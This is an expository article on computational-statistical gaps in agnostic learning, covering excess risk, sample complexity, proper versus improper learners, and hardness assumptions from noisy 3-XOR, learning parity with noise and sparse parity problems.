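# Computational-statistical gaps in agnostic learning: why some low-risk estimators cannot be computed in polynomial time

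## What agnostic learning asks for, and what a computational-statistical gap is

Agnostic learning is a mathematical model of machine learning in which a learner sees a finite number of labelled examples and must produce a rule that predicts the labels of new ones. That rule is compared with the best rule in some fixed class, such as the linear rules, without assuming that any rule in the class is correct. Leslie Valiant's 1984 model of "probably approximately correct" (PAC) learning, from which the field grew, assumed that some rule in the class had produced every label. Haussler (1992) and Kearns and colleagues (1994) dropped this assumption. Servedio (2025) writes in *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* that Kearns and colleagues chose the word "agnostic" because the designer of a learning algorithm may know nothing beforehand about where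 the labels come from.

A learner in this model has limited examples and limited computing time. For some classes, a modest number of examples is enough to determine a good predictor, but no known algorithm finds it in a reasonable time. This is called a computational-statistical gap. Such gaps occur across modern statistics. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (Maleki, Sen and colleagues, 2026) gives as standard cases the problems of finding sparse directions of variation in data, communities in a network, and a fully connected group of nodes hidden in a random graph.

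### Risk and excess risk

An example is a pair (x, y), where x describes an object as a string of bits or a vector of numbers, and y is its label. A fixed but unknown distribution generates the examples independently. A predictor h maps x to a guess h(x), and a loss function measures the error of that guess. In classification, where y takes two values, the usual loss is 1 for a wrong guess and 0 for a right one. In regression, where y is a real number, the loss is often the square loss (h(x) − y)². The risk L(h) is the expected loss of h on a fresh example, so under the classification loss it is the probability of a wrong guess.

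For a comparison class H, let L* be the lowest risk of any rule in H. The excess risk of a predictor is its risk minus L*. For every distribution of examples, an agnostic learner must output, with probability at least 1 − δ, a predictor whose excess risk is at most ε. If the best rule in H errs on 30% of cases, a predictor that errs on 31% meets this requirement for ε = 0.01. Because the guarantee is relative to H, it can be of little use when even the best rule in H has high risk.

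Since the distribution is unknown, nobody can compute the risk directly. The obvious approach is to use the average loss on the examples, called the empirical risk, and output the rule in H that minimises it. This method is called empirical risk minimisation (ERM).

### Three kinds of label

A small regression problem illustrates what the agnostic guarantee must cover. Suppose x is 0, 1 or 2 with equal probability, the loss is squared error, and the comparison class is the set of lines through the origin, x ↦ ax.

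Suppose first that y = 2x exactly. A single example with x ≠ 0 determines the slope, and the excess risk is zero from then on.

Next, we add noise to the labels, so that y = 2x + ξ, where a new fair coin toss for each example sets ξ to +1 or −1. The line 2x is still the best predictor, though its risk is now 1. This problem is well-specified because the function that gives the mean of y at each x is in the class. A least-squares fit to n examples estimates the slope with error of order 1/√n. The line ax has excess risk (5/3)(a − 2)², so the excess risk of the fit shrinks like 1/n.

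Finally, let y = x², so that x determines the label without noise. The example (1, 1) points to slope 1 and the example (2, 4) to slope 2. No single slope fits both, so the problem is misspecified. The best line is 1.8x, with risk 4/15, and the leftover y − 1.8x is a fixed function of x, equal to −0.8 at x = 1 and +0.4 at x = 2. In the well-specified problem the leftover had mean zero at every x, a condition that Foster and Risteski (2019) write as E[ξ | X] = 0 in *Sum-of-squares meets square loss*. Here the leftover is only uncorrelated with x over the whole distribution (−0.8 × 1 + 0.4 × 2 = 0), which is a much weaker property. An algorithm whose analysis relies on the stronger condition loses its guarantee.

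The excess risk still falls like 1/n in this last case because the square loss is curved, so small errors in the slope raise the risk only slightly. Learning theorists call 1/n a fast rate and 1/√n a slow rate. Halving the excess risk takes twice the data at the fast rate and four times the data at the slow one. Slow rates can arise even in simple classification problems. Suppose the class contains only two rules, "always 1" and "always 0", and each label is a coin toss that gives 1 with probability either 1/2 + γ or 1/2 − γ. The wrong rule has excess risk 2γ, and finding out which way the coin leans takes on the order of 1/γ² tosses. With n tosses, a learner cannot reliably detect a lean of about 1/√n, so its excess risk can be of order 1/√n.

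A misspecified learning problem is often no easier when its labels are deterministic than when they are noisy. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity of Deterministic Agnostic PAC Learning* (Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues, 2026) studies labels that follow a fixed function outside the class. Its lower bound uses a large set of individually rare points, with each point's label fixed permanently by one toss of a slightly biased coin. A learner that seldom sees the same point twice gains almost nothing from labels that never change. If any two rules in the class disagree on at most K points, memorising labels does help, and for a fixed VC dimension (a measure of the richness of a class, defined below) about K^(1/3)/ε examples suffice, up to logarithmic factors. Without such a limit on disagreements, the slow 1/ε² rate applies again, by a 2014 result of Ben-David and Urner.

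### What unlimited computing can achieve

In classification, the amount of data a class requires depends mainly on its Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension d, the size of the largest set of points that the rules in the class can label in all 2^d possible ways. Halfspaces, the rules that split m-dimensional space with a flat boundary, have VC dimension m + 1. ERM reaches excess risk ε with a number of examples of order (d + log(1/δ))/ε², and no learner can improve on that order in the worst case. Zou (2026) restates this result in *The Optimal Sample Complexity of Agnostic PAC Learning for Partial Concept Classes* and extends the rate to rules that are undefined on part of the input space. With n examples, the excess risk is about √(d/n). When some rule in the class is perfect, ε replaces ε² in the sample size and the excess risk becomes about d/n.

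Most problems lie between these two cases, with a best rule that is good but imperfect. In August 2026 Mathiasen, Qian and Zhivotovskiy (2026), in *An Optimal Agnostic PAC Algorithm*, settled what happens there. From n examples their learner guarantees, with probability at least 1 − δ,

excess risk ≤ C · ( √( L*(d + log(1/δ)) / n ) + (d + log(1/δ)) / n ),

where C is a universal constant. A lower bound that goes back to Devroye, Györfi and Lugosi has the same form with a smaller constant. It holds for every learner, whatever its running time and whatever kind of predictor it outputs. Take d = 100 and a million examples, and ignore C and the confidence term. The bound is then roughly 0.005 if the best rule errs a quarter of the time, 0.001 if it errs once in a hundred, and 0.0001 if it never errs. The constant in the theorem is 7 × 10⁸, so the result concerns the order of growth and has no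 direct use in planning a data set.

*Revisiting Agnostic PAC Learning* (2024) showed that plain ERM is worse than the lower bound by a factor that grows as the best-in-class error shrinks, and gave the first learner that provably beats ERM in the agnostic setting. These differences are logarithmic, tiny compared with the gaps caused by limits on computing time.

The construction of Mathiasen and colleagues also shows that such theorems have little to do with running time. To predict one held-out label among n, it treats the 2^n possible labellings of the points as the corners of a cube. The known labels leave two candidate corners, joined by an edge, and a direction assigned to that edge gives the prediction. The proof is statistically sound. It establishes that a good assignment of directions exists for the entire cube, then picks the first good one in a fixed ordering of all possible assignments.

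### Why searching the class takes so long

ERM has the same problem in a simpler form. A conjunction is a rule such as "attribute 3 is present and attribute 17 is absent". With 100 yes/no attributes, there are 3^100 conjunctions, because each attribute can be required to be present, required to be absent, or left out.

For a loss between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that one given rule's empirical risk strays from its true risk by more than ε/2. That chance is at most 2·exp(−nε²/2). Adding it up over all the rules gives 2|H|·exp(−nε²/2), which drops below δ as soon as

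n ≥ (2/ε²) · ln(2|H|/δ).

Every empirical risk is then accurate to within ε/2. The empirical risk of the rule chosen by the search can be too low by up to ε/2, and that of the best rule can be too high by up to ε/2, so the chosen rule's excess risk is at most ε. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, the formula gives about 23,000 examples. An exhaustive search would have to check about 5 × 10^47 rules, which at a billion a second takes more than 10^31 years. The number of examples needed grows with the logarithm of the size of the class, while the search time grows with the size itself. Servedio points out that, by the same argument, a polynomial number of examples is enough to learn the class of all Boolean circuits of polynomial size if running time is unlimited.

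Some problems don't require exhaustive search. Least squares finds the best line from a formula. Conjunctions are also easy to learn if one of them really did produce the labels. The learner starts with the conjunction of all 200 conditions (each attribute present, each attribute absent), goes through the positive examples, and removes every condition that one of them violates. This is quick, and the remaining conjunction is consistent with the data. If no conjunction produced the labels, the method can fail, because a single wrongly labelled positive example can make the learner remove conditions that belong in the best rule. For agnostic learning of conjunctions over m attributes, the fastest general method in Servedio's survey takes time m^O(√(m·log(1/ε))), which is faster than brute force but far from polynomial.

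"Polynomial time" here means that the number of steps is at most a polynomial in the dimension, 1/ε and 1/δ. Daniely, Linial and Shalev-Shwartz (2013), in *From average case complexity to improper learning complexity*, also require that the learner's output be evaluable on a new x in polynomial time. Otherwise a learner could output its raw examples as the "predictor" and run the whole search at prediction time.

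### The gap and its two forms

R_stat(n) is the smallest excess risk that any estimator can guarantee from n examples, and R_poly(n) is the smallest that a polynomial-time estimator can guarantee. R_poly(n) is never smaller than R_stat(n). A computational-statistical gap exists when R_poly(n) is larger by more than constant or logarithmic factors, typically by a power of the dimension.

Theorems can bound R_stat without unproven assumptions. Any analysed polynomial-time algorithm gives an upper bound on R_poly, but no one can yet bound R_poly from below without an assumption. If P = NP, meaning that every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve, then ERM becomes feasible for practically every class of interest and the gaps close. Each claimed gap therefore rests on a hypothesis at least as strong as P ≠ NP. The usual hypotheses in agnostic learning are stronger,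 and concern the hardness of noisy 3-XOR (random equations in ±1 variables, some with the wrong right-hand side) and noisy parities.

Some gaps, called sample gaps, close with more data. Foster and Risteski study predicting the entries of a d × d × d table of numbers, a tensor, where the comparison class is the tensors of rank r. An estimator with unlimited time attains excess risk of order rd/n, while their polynomial-time algorithm attains r²d^(3/2)/n against low-rank tensors with orthogonal components, up to logarithmic factors. Both bounds fall at the fast rate, 1/n, but for d = 10,000 and r = 1 the algorithm requires about a hundred times as many examples for the same accuracy.

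Sparse linear regression, in which only k of d coefficients are nonzero, has a wider gap between the known methods. Buhai, Ding and Tiegel (2024), in *Computational-Statistical Gaps for Improper Learning in Sparse Linear Regression*, state that non-trivial prediction statistically requires on the order of k·log(d/k) examples, but that no known polynomial-time method works with fewer than about d unless the model satisfies extra conditions. With k = 10 and d = 1,000,000, that is roughly a hundred examples compared with a million. Their hardness result, derived from a related problem about sparse directions of variation, supports a requirement of order k², not d, for polynomial-time methods, so much of the distance between the best algorithm and the best lower bound remains unexplained.

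In *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs from NP-hardness*, Blanc, Koch and colleagues (2025) construct an artificial class that shows simply why more data can save computation time. Each rule in the class corresponds to a logical formula with n variables. An informative example shows the formula and one bit of an encoded version of its solution. A learner with unlimited time needs only one such example, because it can solve the formula by brute force and so learn the entire rule. A fast learner cannot solve the formula, but after a number of examples proportional to n it has seen most of the encoded solution and can fill in the rest. The class has VC dimension 1. If P ≠ NP, any learner that uses only O(log n) examples takes more than polynomial time. The labels come from a rule in the class, so a sample gap can arise without noise or misspecification.

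In other problems no amount of data helps a polynomial-time learner. Valiant's original paper already gave an example, cryptographic families of pseudorandom functions. Each function is quick to compute with its secret key, but without the key no polynomial-time algorithm can distinguish it from a random function. There are only 2^n keys of n bits, so by the counting argument above a polynomial number of examples determines the function. Yet no polynomial-time learner can predict its values better than chance, because such a learner could be used to distinguish it from a random function. Halfspaces are the main natural example in the agnostic setting. *Statistical Query Lower Bounds for Smoothed Agnostic Learning* (2026) notes that every class of bounded VC dimension is statistically tractable, and contrasts this with earlier superpolynomial lower bounds that apply to halfspaces even when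 the learner need only do slightly better than guessing.

With a sample gap, R_poly still tends to zero, but it needs more examples than R_stat to do so. If the problem is hard at any sample size, R_poly stays above some fixed positive level for every n that is polynomial in the dimension, and a polynomial-time algorithm has no time to read more examples than that. Blanc and colleagues call the two kinds of result incomparable. Hardness at any sample size is the stronger negative result, but proving a sample gap also requires exhibiting an efficient algorithm that works given enough data.

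### Proper and improper learners

A proper learner must output a member of the comparison class, while an improper learner may output any predictor that is quick to evaluate. In the example with y = x², a proper learner can at best return the line 1.8x, but an improper learner may return x², which has negative excess risk.

What a lower bound means depends on this distinction. For instance, finding a 3-term DNF formula (three conjunctions joined by "or") that fits a set of examples is as hard as colouring a graph with three colours so that no edge joins two nodes of the same colour, which is an NP-complete problem. In the translation Servedio sets out, each node i becomes a positive example, a string of 1s with a 0 in place i. Each edge becomes a negative example, a string of 1s with 0s in the places of its two endpoints. Some 3-term DNF formula fits all these examples exactly when the graph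 has a valid colouring. So no polynomial-time proper learner exists for this class unless randomised algorithms can solve every NP problem in polynomial time.

Yet the class is easy to learn. By the distributive law, every 3-term DNF formula equals a conjunction of clauses, each joining at most three conditions with "or". Over m attributes there are at most (2m)³ such clauses. A learner can treat each clause as a new attribute and run the striking-out method for conjunctions on the enlarged list, which produces an accurate predictor in polynomial time. This predictor is a conjunction of clauses rather than a 3-term DNF formula, so the hardness came entirely from the required output format.

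Servedio reports that if P ≠ NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can always find a halfspace that is right on 51% of the examples, even when some halfspace is right on 99% of them. This is about as strong as a lower bound for proper agnostic learning of halfspaces could be, but it leaves open whether a different kind of predictor would do better. Requiring the learner to output a halfspace does not always make learning much slower. For inputs with a Gaussian distribution, *Proper Agnostic Learning of Functions of Halfspaces under Gaussian Marginals* (2026) gives a proper learner for a single halfspace that runs nearly as fast as the best improper one.

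A gap as defined above compares polynomial-time estimators with all estimators, so only a lower bound that covers improper learners can establish one. Such bounds are harder to prove than bounds for proper learners alone. As Daniely and colleagues explain, the standard proof for proper learners shows that it is hard to tell whether any rule in the class fits a sample perfectly. An improper learner can fit the sample with a rule from outside the class, so its success doesn't show that a rule in the class fits too. Daniely and colleagues therefore replaced the arbitrary sample that no rule in the class fits with one whose labels are random, because no learner, proper or improper, can predict random labels better than chance.

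## Noisy XOR equations and noisy parities: the problems assumed to be hard

A lower bound built on random labels works only if no efficient algorithm can distinguish those labels from labels that follow a hidden rule. In the main results on agnostic learning, the hidden rule comes from a system of equations modulo 2. Such a system is easy to solve when every equation is correct. When a fixed fraction of the equations are wrong, the known polynomial-time methods need far more equations than are information-theoretically necessary, and for some versions no known polynomial-time method works.

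### Noisy 3-XOR

A 3-XOR equation fixes the product of three of d unknowns x1, …, xd, each equal to +1 or −1. An example is x2·x5·x9 = −1. The name comes from writing each xi as (−1)^(si) for a bit si. Multiplying the signs then amounts to adding the bits modulo 2, which is the "exclusive or" (XOR) operation.

Bresler and Harbuzova (2026) define the noisy problem in *Average-Case Reductions for k-XOR and Tensor PCA*. A planted instance has a hidden assignment x* of signs to the unknowns. Each of its m equations contains three unknowns chosen at random, and its right-hand side is the product of their hidden values, flipped with probability η. In a random instance, the triples have the same distribution but each right-hand side is a fair coin toss, so the triples alone cannot be used to tell the two kinds of instance apart. The bias ρ = 1 − 2η measures the strength of the signal, and it is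 1 without noise and 0 when the right-hand sides are pure noise.

To illustrate the effect of noise, suppose the hidden assignment to five unknowns is (+1, −1, −1, +1, −1) and one of six equations has the wrong sign.

| Equation | Left-hand side | True value | Observed value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | x1·x2·x3 | +1 | +1 |
| 2 | x1·x2·x4 | −1 | +1 |
| 3 | x1·x3·x4 | −1 | −1 |
| 4 | x2·x3·x4 | +1 | +1 |
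| 5 | x1·x3·x5 | +1 | +1 |
| 6 | x1·x4·x5 | −1 | −1 |

With the true values, multiplying equations 1 to 4 gives x1·x2·x3·x4 = +1, because each of x1, …, x4 occurs three times and a squared sign is 1. Dividing by equation 4 gives x1 = +1, and dividing by equations 3, 2 and 1 gives x2 = −1, x3 = −1 and x4 = +1. Equation 5 then gives x5 = −1, and equation 6 confirms it. Gaussian elimination does the same thing systematically, in about d³ steps for d unknowns.

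With the observed values, the system has no solution. Every unknown occurs an even number of times in equations 1, 2, 5 and 6 together, so their right-hand sides should multiply to +1, but they multiply to −1. The contradiction doesn't show which of the four is wrong. Flipping the right-hand side of equation 1 instead of equation 2 gives a consistent system with solution (+1, −1, +1, −1, +1). Flipping equation 5 gives (−1, +1, −1, −1, −1), and flipping equation 6 gives (−1, +1, −1, −1, +1). Each of these solutions satisfies five of the six original equations, as the hidden assignment does. An error in equation 3 or 4 would be worse, because elimination would return a wrong answer without any contradiction.

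No amount of computing could resolve this instance, because six equations on five unknowns contain too little information. Even if the right-hand sides were chosen by coin toss, the equations would be consistent half the time.

### Search, distinguishing and refutation

Kothari, Lin and Manohar (2026), in *Strongly Refuting Semirandom Linear Systems in Subexponential Time*, separate three tasks, including search and distinguishing. In search, the algorithm receives a planted instance and must find the hidden assignment. In distinguishing, it must decide whether a given instance is planted or random.

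In the refutation version, the algorithm must output an upper bound on the fraction of equations that any assignment can satisfy. The bound must be correct on every input and, with high probability, close to 1/2 on a random instance. Gaussian elimination certifies only that every assignment fails at least one equation. *Strongly refuting all semi-random Boolean CSPs* (Abascal, Guruswami and Kothari, 2020) calls this weak refutation. In random instances, and in planted ones with appreciable noise, every assignment fails far more than one equation.

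Given enough equations, an algorithm for search or refutation can also distinguish planted instances from random ones. If a search algorithm finds an assignment that satisfies 90% of a long list of equations, the instance was almost certainly planted. If a refutation algorithm certifies that no assignment satisfies 60% of them, the instance cannot have been planted. Turning a distinguishing algorithm into a search or refutation algorithm is harder. According to *Algorithms for Sparse LPN and LSPN Against Low-noise* (Chen, Shu and Zhou, 2024), the standard conversions to search need many more equations or succeed only with small probability. Refutation appears to be harder still, since failing to find a good assignment does not prove that none exists.

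### How many equations are enough

Without a time limit, a constant multiple of d equations suffices at a fixed noise rate, by the same argument that bounds the sample size for ERM. If the right-hand sides are coin tosses, Hoeffding's inequality bounds the probability that a given assignment satisfies at least 70% of m equations by e^(−0.08m). There are 2^d assignments, so beyond about 9d equations, it is very unlikely that any of them reaches 70%. In a planted instance with η = 0.1, the hidden assignment satisfies about 90% of the equations, so an exhaustive search would find it.

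The number of equations needed grows as the signal weakens. Mao (2026) puts it at order d/ρ² in *Near Optimal Algorithms for Noisy k-XOR under Low-Degree Heuristic*, because each noisy equation carries only about ρ² bits of information about a secret of d bits. Schmidhuber and Hastings (2026) prove in *The Kikuchi Hierarchy is Sharp for kXOR* that recovering every unknown takes a further factor of log d. With fewer equations, some unknowns occur too rarely or not at all.

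Polynomial-time methods need about d^(3/2) equations at a fixed noise rate. For the distinguishing version, the simplest method compares the right-hand sides of equations that have the same triple of variables. Bangachev (2026) describes it as folklore in *A Short Note on Algorithms For The Noisy k-XOR Problem*. There are about d³/6 triples, so m random equations contain about 3m²/d³ pairs with the same triple, or about 48 pairs when m = 4d^(3/2). At η = 0.1, the two right-hand sides of such a pair agree with probability 0.82 in a planted instance and 0.5 in a random one, so the expected number of agreements is about 39 in the planted instance and 24 in the random one. With far fewer than d^(3/2) equations, there are usually no repeated triples.

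### Where d^(3/2) comes from in refutation

Repeated triples give no information about the best assignment for a whole system, so refutation needs a different method, which has the same threshold. The method is easiest to explain for equations with two unknowns (2-XOR). Define the advantage V(x) of an assignment x as the share of equations it satisfies minus the share it violates. In their lecture notes *Refuting constraint satisfaction problems*, Kothari and Tudose (2025) write this advantage as xᵀAx, where the d × d matrix A holds the right-hand sides, suitably scaled. Since x has squared length d, V(x) is at most d times the norm of A, the largest factor by which A can stretch a vector. A computer can calculate the norm quickly, and the resulting bound holds for all 2^d assignments. When the right-hand sides are random, their signs largely cancel and the bound is of order √(d·log d/m),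 which is small once m is well above d·log d.

Equations with four unknowns reduce to this case if we replace each product xi·xj with a new unknown. There are about d² new unknowns, and each 4-XOR equation relates two of them, so the threshold rises to about d²·log d.

Three unknowns do not divide evenly, and splitting each triple into a single unknown and a pair leads to a threshold of about d², which is too high. The better method combines equations that share an unknown. Multiplying x1·x2·x3 = b by x1·x4·x5 = b′ removes x1 and leaves the 4-XOR equation x2·x3·x4·x5 = b·b′.

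The bookkeeping goes as follows. Assign each equation to one of its unknowns, so that each unknown xi receives about m/d equations. Let Si be the sum, over the equations assigned to xi, of the right-hand side times the other two unknowns. Then V = (1/m)·Σ xi·Si, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

V² ≤ (d/m²) · Σ Si².

Expanding the squares gives pairs of equations assigned to the same unknown, including each equation paired with itself. The self-pairs contribute d/m, which is negligible once m is well above d. The remaining pairs, about m²/d of them, form a 4-XOR system.

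Now arrange this system in a matrix with d² rows and d² columns. Each row stands for two unknowns, one from each of the combined equations, and each column for the two that are left. *Strongly Refuting Random CSPs Below the Spectral Threshold* (2016), by Raghavendra, Rao and Schramm, uses this crossed arrangement. A row has about m²/d³ nonzero entries on average. If the signs behaved independently, the norm would be about the square root of that, m/d^(3/2), up to logarithmic factors. The vector of products xj·xl has squared length d², so

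V² ≤ d/m + (d/m²) · d² · m/d^(3/2) = d/m + d^(3/2)/m.

The bound becomes small when m is well above d^(3/2). If the indices were not crossed, and each row stood for the two remaining unknowns of a single equation, the norm would be at least about m/d and the method would again need d² equations.

The weak point in this calculation is its assumption about the signs, because the m²/d combined equations reuse only m independent right-hand sides. Barak and Moitra still proved the norm bound, with a long calculation that uses the randomness of the triples. Abascal and colleagues later reached the same threshold, up to logarithmic factors, for arbitrary triples with random right-hand sides, where that norm bound can fail. For random triples, *A Ihara-Bass Formula for Non-Boolean Matrices and Strong Refutations of Random CSPs* (2022) removed the logarithmic factors.

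### Trading running time for equations

Between d and d^(3/2) equations there is a continuous exchange. For a chosen level ℓ, known algorithms run in time d^O(ℓ) and need about

m ≈ d^(3/2) / √ℓ

equations at a fixed noise rate. Reducing the number of equations tenfold therefore multiplies ℓ, and with it the exponent of the running time, by a hundred. With d^1.4 equations, ℓ is about d^0.2 and the running time is roughly e^(d^0.2), ignoring logarithms in the exponent. For equations with k unknowns the requirement is d^(k/2)/ℓ^(k/2−1).

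Raghavendra, Rao and Schramm established this tradeoff for refutation, up to logarithmic factors. A later, simpler proof uses Kikuchi matrices, which Kothari and Tudose explain for 4-XOR. Each row and column of the matrix corresponds to a set of ℓ unknowns. If the unknowns that lie in exactly one of the sets S and T are the four unknowns of some equation, the entry for S and T is that equation's right-hand side. Otherwise it is zero. Let yS be the product of the unknowns in S. In yS·yT the shared unknowns cancel and the product of the four remains, so the larger matrix still encodes the advantage V. Each equation fills many entries. The number of nonzero entries in a row grows like ℓ², and the cancellation among random signs improves enough to reduce the bound to √(d²·log d/(mℓ)). However, the matrix has about d^ℓ rows. For 3-XOR, the same construction is applied after combining pairs of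 equations.

The matching search algorithm for planted instances came later. *Solving Random Planted CSPs Below the n^(k/2) Threshold* (Basu, Hsieh and colleagues, ICALP 2026) gives an algorithm that recovers the hidden assignment in time d^O(ℓ) from about d·(d/ℓ)^(1/2)·log d equations when k = 3 and the noise rate is fixed. An earlier polynomial-time method found the assignment in one step, by certifying that it was the unique best one. That certificate depends on how well connected the graph behind the matrix is. The connectivity weakens as ℓ grows, so relying on it would have required more equations by a factor polynomial in ℓ. The new algorithm first solves a sum-of-squares relaxation, a convex program that approximates the hard optimisation problem and whose size grows with ℓ. This gives an assignment that is wrong on only a vanishing share of the unknowns, and a separate rounding procedure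 then corrects the remaining errors.

Their algorithm performs poorly on weak signals because the leading term in the number of equations it needs grows like 1/ρ^11. Halving the bias ρ multiplies that term by about 2,000, whereas the information in the equations falls only by a factor of four. Mao reduced the dependence to 1/ρ², which is optimal, and removed the factor log d, but only for ℓ up to about log d/log log d. In July 2026 Schmidhuber and Hastings covered nearly the whole range of ℓ, again without the factor log d, for distinguishing, approximate recovery and refutation. They rescale the Kikuchi matrix so that a few rows with unusually many nonzero entries no longer dominate its norm. Removing the logarithm matters because the necessary ℓ for 3-XOR is proportional to 1/m², where m is the number of equations, so a factor of log d in m multiplies the exponent of the running time by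 (log d)².

These figures assume that η stays fixed as d grows. If η is well below 1/d, the distinguishing version is easy with d + 1 equations. Gaussian elimination finds a set of equations whose left-hand sides cancel. In a planted instance, probably none of these equations is wrong, so their right-hand sides multiply to +1. In a random instance, the product is equally likely to be +1 or −1. For the range in between, where η = d^(−c) for some c between 0 and 1, Bangachev's algorithm distinguishes with slightly more than d^(2−c) equations. Earlier methods, including that of Chen and colleagues, need d^(3−2c). At c = 0.8, that is d^1.2 instead of d^1.4. The algorithm picks d^c of the unknowns and keeps the equations that contain exactly one of them. The other two unknowns in each equation form an edge in a graph, where short cycles are easy to find. Multiplying the equations around a cycle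 cancels every unknown outside the chosen set, and Gaussian elimination then cancels the chosen ones.

### Learning parity with noise

A parity function is defined by a subset of its n input bits, and its value is 1 when an odd number of the bits in that subset are 1. In learning parity with noise (LPN), each example is a uniformly random n-bit string labelled with the parity of a hidden subset, and each label is flipped independently with probability η. Each example is a linear equation modulo 2, as in 3-XOR, but it contains about n/2 unknowns instead of three. The problem is well-specified because the best parity function has risk η and its errors are independent noise. The counting argument for 3-XOR also applies, so on the order of n examples determine the subset when the noise rate is fixed.

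Blum, Kalai and Wasserman (2003), in *Noise-Tolerant Learning, the Parity Problem, and the Statistical Query Model*, calculated why Gaussian elimination fails here. If one adds s examples modulo 2, the sum of their labels is correct with probability

1/2 + (1/2)(1 − 2η)^s.

Gaussian elimination typically adds together a number of examples proportional to n. At noise rate η = 0.1, the label of a sum of s = 50 examples is correct only about 0.0007 percentage points more often than a coin toss, and at s = 500 the advantage is far too small to detect. A useful combination must therefore consist of few examples.

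Their algorithm finds short combinations by starting with a very large number of strings. If n = 63, for example, it can divide each string into three blocks of 21 bits.

1. Draw 3 × 2^21 examples, about 6.3 million, and group them by their last block.
2. In each group pick one example, add it to all the others and discard it. The last block of every remaining example is now zero. This costs at most 2^21 examples, one per group.
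3. Do the same with the middle block. At least 2^21 examples remain, each the sum of four original ones, and only their first block is random.
4. Look for the string that has a 1 in the first place and 0 everywhere else. It is present with probability about 63%. Its label is the first bit of the hidden subset, correct at η = 0.1 with probability 0.70.

Repeating this with fresh examples and taking the majority gives the first bit, and reordering the positions gives the others. Brute force would have to check 2^63 subsets, about 9 × 10^18. In general the algorithm uses (1/2)·log n blocks, so each final example is the sum of only about √n/2 original ones. Using more, shorter blocks would create fewer groups, so each run would need fewer examples, but the labels would be noisier. The chosen number of blocks balances these effects, and the running time and the number of examples are both 2^O(n/log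 n).

Lyubashevsky showed in 2005 that, for any small constant γ > 0, n^(1+γ) examples are enough if the running time may rise to 2^O(n/log log n). His method creates extra examples by adding random small groups of the original ones. Kothari and colleagues report that nobody has improved the growth rate of either algorithm in more than twenty years. In September 2026 they gave the first refutation algorithms for LPN faster than exhaustive search, with matching running times. The method of Blum, Kalai and Wasserman does not refute by itself, because the combinations it forms can look random even when the system has a good assignment. Kothari and colleagues combine all pairs of equations within equal-sized groups. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, an assignment with a large advantage in the original system then keeps a smaller but definite advantage in the new one. Once all the left-hand sides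 have cancelled, the share of wrong right-hand sides gives a valid bound.

### Sparse noisy parity

In sparse noisy parity, the examples are still uniformly random strings, but the hidden subset has only k of the n bits. This leaves far fewer candidates, and at a fixed noise rate about k·log n examples determine the subset. For n = 1,000 and k = 10, there are 2.6 × 10^23 possible subsets. At η = 0.1, about 730 examples are enough to rule out every wrong subset with 99% probability, by the Hoeffding argument with the same 70% cut-off. Checking the subsets one by one takes time of order n^k.

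Two faster methods work when there is no noise. With order n examples, Gaussian elimination solves the problem in polynomial time. With only about k·log n examples, the fastest method mentioned in *On the Hardness of Learning Sparse Parities* (Bhattacharyya, Gadekar and colleagues, 2015) takes time n^(k/2). One way to reach that exponent is to compute the parities of every set of k/2 bits on all the examples, then sort the results to quickly find two sets whose parities add up to the labels.

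Noise turns the exact match into an approximate one, so the algorithm must find a pair of long lists that agree slightly more often than chance. In 2015, Gregory Valiant showed how to speed up this search with fast matrix multiplication. The best version that Chen and colleagues cite for a fixed noise rate takes time of order (n/k)^(ωk/3), where ω is the exponent of matrix multiplication. This running time's exponent is at most 0.8k, which improves on brute force but still grows in proportion to k.

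Low noise also makes this problem easier. *On learning k-parities with and without noise* (2015) gives an algorithm that guesses which labels are wrong, corrects them and runs a noiseless learner. It was the first to beat n^(k/2) with a non-trivial amount of noise. Chen and colleagues instead choose k/η of the n bits at random, and these include the hidden subset with probability about (ηn/k)^(−k). When they do, Gaussian elimination succeeds if a sample of about k/η examples contains no wrong label, which has probability of order e^(−k). The running time is (ηn/k)^k up to a factor exponential in k, which improves on all previous methods when η lies between k/n and √(k/n).

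For fixed k, all these running times are polynomial, so the problem is hard only when k grows with n. *Approximating the Number of Relevant Variables in a Parity Implies Proper Learning* (2024) lists finding a polynomial-time algorithm for any growing k as a long-standing open problem. *Constructive Approximation under Carleman's Condition, with Applications to Smoothed Analysis* (2025) states the stronger conjecture that no algorithm runs in time n^o(k), even with unlimited examples.

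### Two meanings of "sparse"

Two different problems have nearly the same name. "Sparse LPN" usually means noisy k-XOR, where each equation contains few unknowns and the secret is arbitrary. "Learning sparse parities with noise" usually means the problem where the examples are dense and the secret has few nonzero bits. But Schmidhuber and Hastings give "sparse learning parities with noise" as another name for k-XOR. *Memory-Sample Lower Bounds for Learning Parity with Noise* (2021) calls the k-XOR version "learning from noisy sparse linear equations", which avoids the ambiguity.

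| | Noisy 3-XOR | LPN | Sparse noisy parity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unknowns per equation | 3 of d | about n/2 | about n/2 |
| Secret | any d signs | any subset of n bits | k of n bits |
| Data needed without a time limit | about d | about n | about k·log n |
| Best known methods at fixed noise | polynomial time from about d^(3/2) equations | time 2^O(n/log n) | time about (n/k)^(0.8k) |

The difference determines which kind of gap each problem can produce. 3-XOR has only about d³/6 possible left-hand sides. As equations accumulate, these overlap and eventually repeat, which lets a polynomial-time algorithm average out the noise. Hardness assumptions about 3-XOR therefore concern instances with fewer than d^(3/2) equations, and the lower bounds they yield are sample gaps.

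Parity examples are drawn from 2^n possible strings, so a polynomial number of them almost never includes a repeat. A modest number of examples determines the secret, but no known algorithm finds it in polynomial time when k grows with n, even with more examples. A learning problem that inherits this difficulty is hard at any sample size.

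## From a learner to a test for random labels

The difficulty of noisy XOR equations carries over to learning problems because an agnostic learner can also be used to test for random labels. Suppose the labels in a list of examples either follow some rule in the comparison class fairly well or are fair coin tosses. Anyone with a learner for the class can tell which. If no fast procedure can make that distinction, no fast learner exists.

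### The hold-out test

When labels and predictions are each +1 or −1, the correlation of a predictor h with the labels is the average of y·h(x), which equals 1 minus twice the error rate. An error rate of 40% gives a correlation of 0.2, and guessing by coin toss gives a correlation of 0.

1. Split the list into two halves.
2. Run the learner on the first half to obtain a predictor h.
3. Measure the error of h on the second half. Output "structure" if it lies clearly below 50%, and "noise" otherwise.

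The learner fixes h before it sees any label in the second half. If the labels are coin tosses, those in the second half are independent of h, so h errs on each of them with probability exactly 1/2, whatever predictor h is and however long the learner took to find it. The measured error therefore differs from 50% only by chance.

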